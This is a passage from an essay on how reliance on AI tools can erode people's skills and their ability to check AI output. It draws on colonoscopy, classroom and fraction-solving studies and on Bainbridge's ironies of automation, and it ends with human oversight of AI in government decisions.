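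A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), supports this possibility. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
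| Unaided rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Later unaided rate | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| When doctors worked unaided later | On days between AI-assisted days | After the AI had gone |

In Norway the AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, whose rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent. Their rate was 36.3 per cent after the AI was removed, but the patients were older by then, and after adjusting for such differences there was no gain or loss. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish decline may be a temporary effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI. Their study could have missed a modest loss among the inexperienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase and the group was gaining experience throughout.

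*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That is very little evidence that doctors will forget how to do their jobs, though the fear is reasonable.

### Learning with the answer at hand

The evidence is better on people who are still learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 mathematics students. The students came from about fifty classes at a Turkish high school, and the experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a version instructed to protect learning, and some without AI. They all then took a test without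 AI.

| | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor version | 127% better | About the same |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* explains that the tutor version gave hints without giving away the answer. It avoided the harm, but the students who used it learned no more than those who practised alone, despite doing far better on the practice problems. A teacher who judged by those problems would have thought both chatbots were working.

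The same pattern appears over longer periods. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores were higher and their closed-book exam scores lower. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who took it up may have differed in other ways.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether a single short session of AI help could have an effect. They recruited American adults online to solve fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, but lost access without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, they solved 57 per cent of those three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout.

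A flaw in the experiment's design caused part of that gap. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who could not solve three of the earlier problems, but a person with GPT-5 could pass this check by copying. In a second experiment, they checked everyone's ability before anyone could use the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 per cent against 77).

They also asked the people with AI how they had used it.

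| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Last problems solved, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the table doesn't prove that copying caused the low scores. People who wanted to finish quickly may have copied first and given up later. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same whether or not they answered correctly, so participants had little reason to persist.

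The people who copied had probably missed some practice or got used to not trying, since a quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to subtract fractions. Neither would matter much after one session, but an apprentice who works this way for years may never acquire the skill a supervisor is supposed to have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also reports a randomised study in which programmers who had access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. That would have made it harder for them to find mistakes in AI code that used the library.

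### Trusting the advice

People can keep their skills and still not use them because they trust the AI too much to check its work. Margondai and colleagues describe a survey of 319 office and professional workers, covering 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confident they were in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. The survey can't show which caused which, and it may be sensible to check less when the AI is good at the task.

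Other experiments suggest that people don't judge this well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which ChatGPT improved people's scores on logical reasoning, but they overestimated how well they had done. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of breast scans in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

People can also trust AI too little. In the medical studies of team performance, doctors who had already given an answer tended to keep it even when the AI was right. Whether people rely on AI too much or too little seems to depend on the task and on when they see the AI's answer, so a designer cannot fix the problem just by telling people to be more sceptical.

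Bainbridge expected people to check reliable machines less well, because operators stop paying attention to a system that has worked for a long time. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but language models often give wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

### Skills worth losing

People have often lost skills to machines without much harm, and Guest treats some of these replacements as neutral. Calculators are the usual example. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem solving. They also cite a review covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is weaker evidence, because healthier people may be more likely to use computers.

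Margondai and colleagues think generative AI might differ from earlier tools, which stored information or did calculations, because it can also do the composing and reasoning. They call this a hypothesis with limited support so far.

One way to decide whether a skill is worth keeping is to ask whether anyone needs it to notice mistakes. A sandwich shop owner who has forgotten long division can still see that a bill for £4,000 is wrong, so she loses little. A translator who has forgotten most of her Polish may not notice that a fluent AI translation of a contract has left out the word "not". Her employer could still manage if a few other people knew Polish well, which is how societies keep many specialised skills.

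### Interfaces that keep people practising

Designers can also build the practice into the tool. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people used AI more when there was less to deter them from asking, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Skill depended more on how much people kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they asked. The paper suggests that an assistant could ask for a first attempt, delay its help or give only part of a hint.

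These measures make the assistant slower, and many users would probably switch to one that just answers. A school can require the slower version, as in the Turkish experiment, but an employer has less reason to. Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for part of each shift has the same difficulty, since a company that bought a machine because it does the job better will be reluctant to turn it off.

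The Polish study also suggests that practice may not be enough. The doctors worked without AI almost half the time, and their results still fell. If inattention was the reason, more days without AI would not have helped much unless they also got feedback on what they had missed.

### Checking by proof or test

A person may not need to match the machine's skill if something else can check its work. Lean can do this for mathematical proofs, and a test suite can do something similar for a program. This avoids Bainbridge's impossible task, because nobody has to follow the machine's reasoning. The person still has to decide what to prove or test, which requires some understanding of the subject, but much less than finding the proof.

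Many mistakes go unchecked. When an AI marks a polyp, a laboratory can examine the tissue to determine whether it is an adenoma. If both the AI and the doctor miss a polyp, there is no tissue to examine, and no one may discover the mistake until the patient has cancer. Software tests also cover only what their authors thought of. If a programmer asks an AI to write both a program and its tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of what she wanted.

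Margondai and colleagues expect people's work to shift towards specifying what they want and checking the results. They note that this shift appears in experiments but hardly yet in data on jobs.

### Authority and the ability to use it

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wanted countries to agree that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers would also have to disclose risks, and independent experts would check how developers managed them. Burnham plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on these terms when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

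Bainbridge had expected people to keep a part in risky systems partly because the public would not accept machines without them. Burnham goes further, because he also wants people to be able to tell when a system is going wrong. A law can give people the formal authority to step in and approve, change or stop what a system does, but it cannot give them the ability to recognise a mistake. An official with both has real control, but one with only the authority may end up approving whatever the machine produces.

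Records of approvals may not show whether an official improves an AI's decisions. Suppose an AI recommends decisions on 1,000 benefit claims and gets 20 wrong. One official approves every recommendation, so 980 of her decisions are correct. Another catches 15 of the 20 mistakes but wrongly blocks 20 sound recommendations, so 975 of his are correct. The first has the better record, though she corrects none of the AI's mistakes. The second is far more useful if a wrong refusal leaves a family unable to pay its rent, while blocking a sound recommendation only delays a claim by a day.

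An office could test how well its officials judge a computer's results by adding claims with known errors and counting how many each official catches. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone raised its failure rate artificially, so the staff would need to know that some of the errors were tests. They would also need enough time to check each claim. Even a skilled official who has to decide 200 claims in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

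Setting goals takes less expertise than judging results. A patient can choose between a longer life and a less painful one without knowing anything about surgery, if someone tells her honestly what each treatment is likely to do. Similarly, voters and governments can say what they want from AI, but they depend on specialists to find out whether they are getting it.

Burnham's proposal relies on such specialists, and his government has put another £500 million into AI testing, cyber defence and related protection. The specialists face Bainbridge's problem too. As AI systems become more capable, inspectors will probably need AI to test them, and someone will need enough skill of their own to notice when the testing system has failed.
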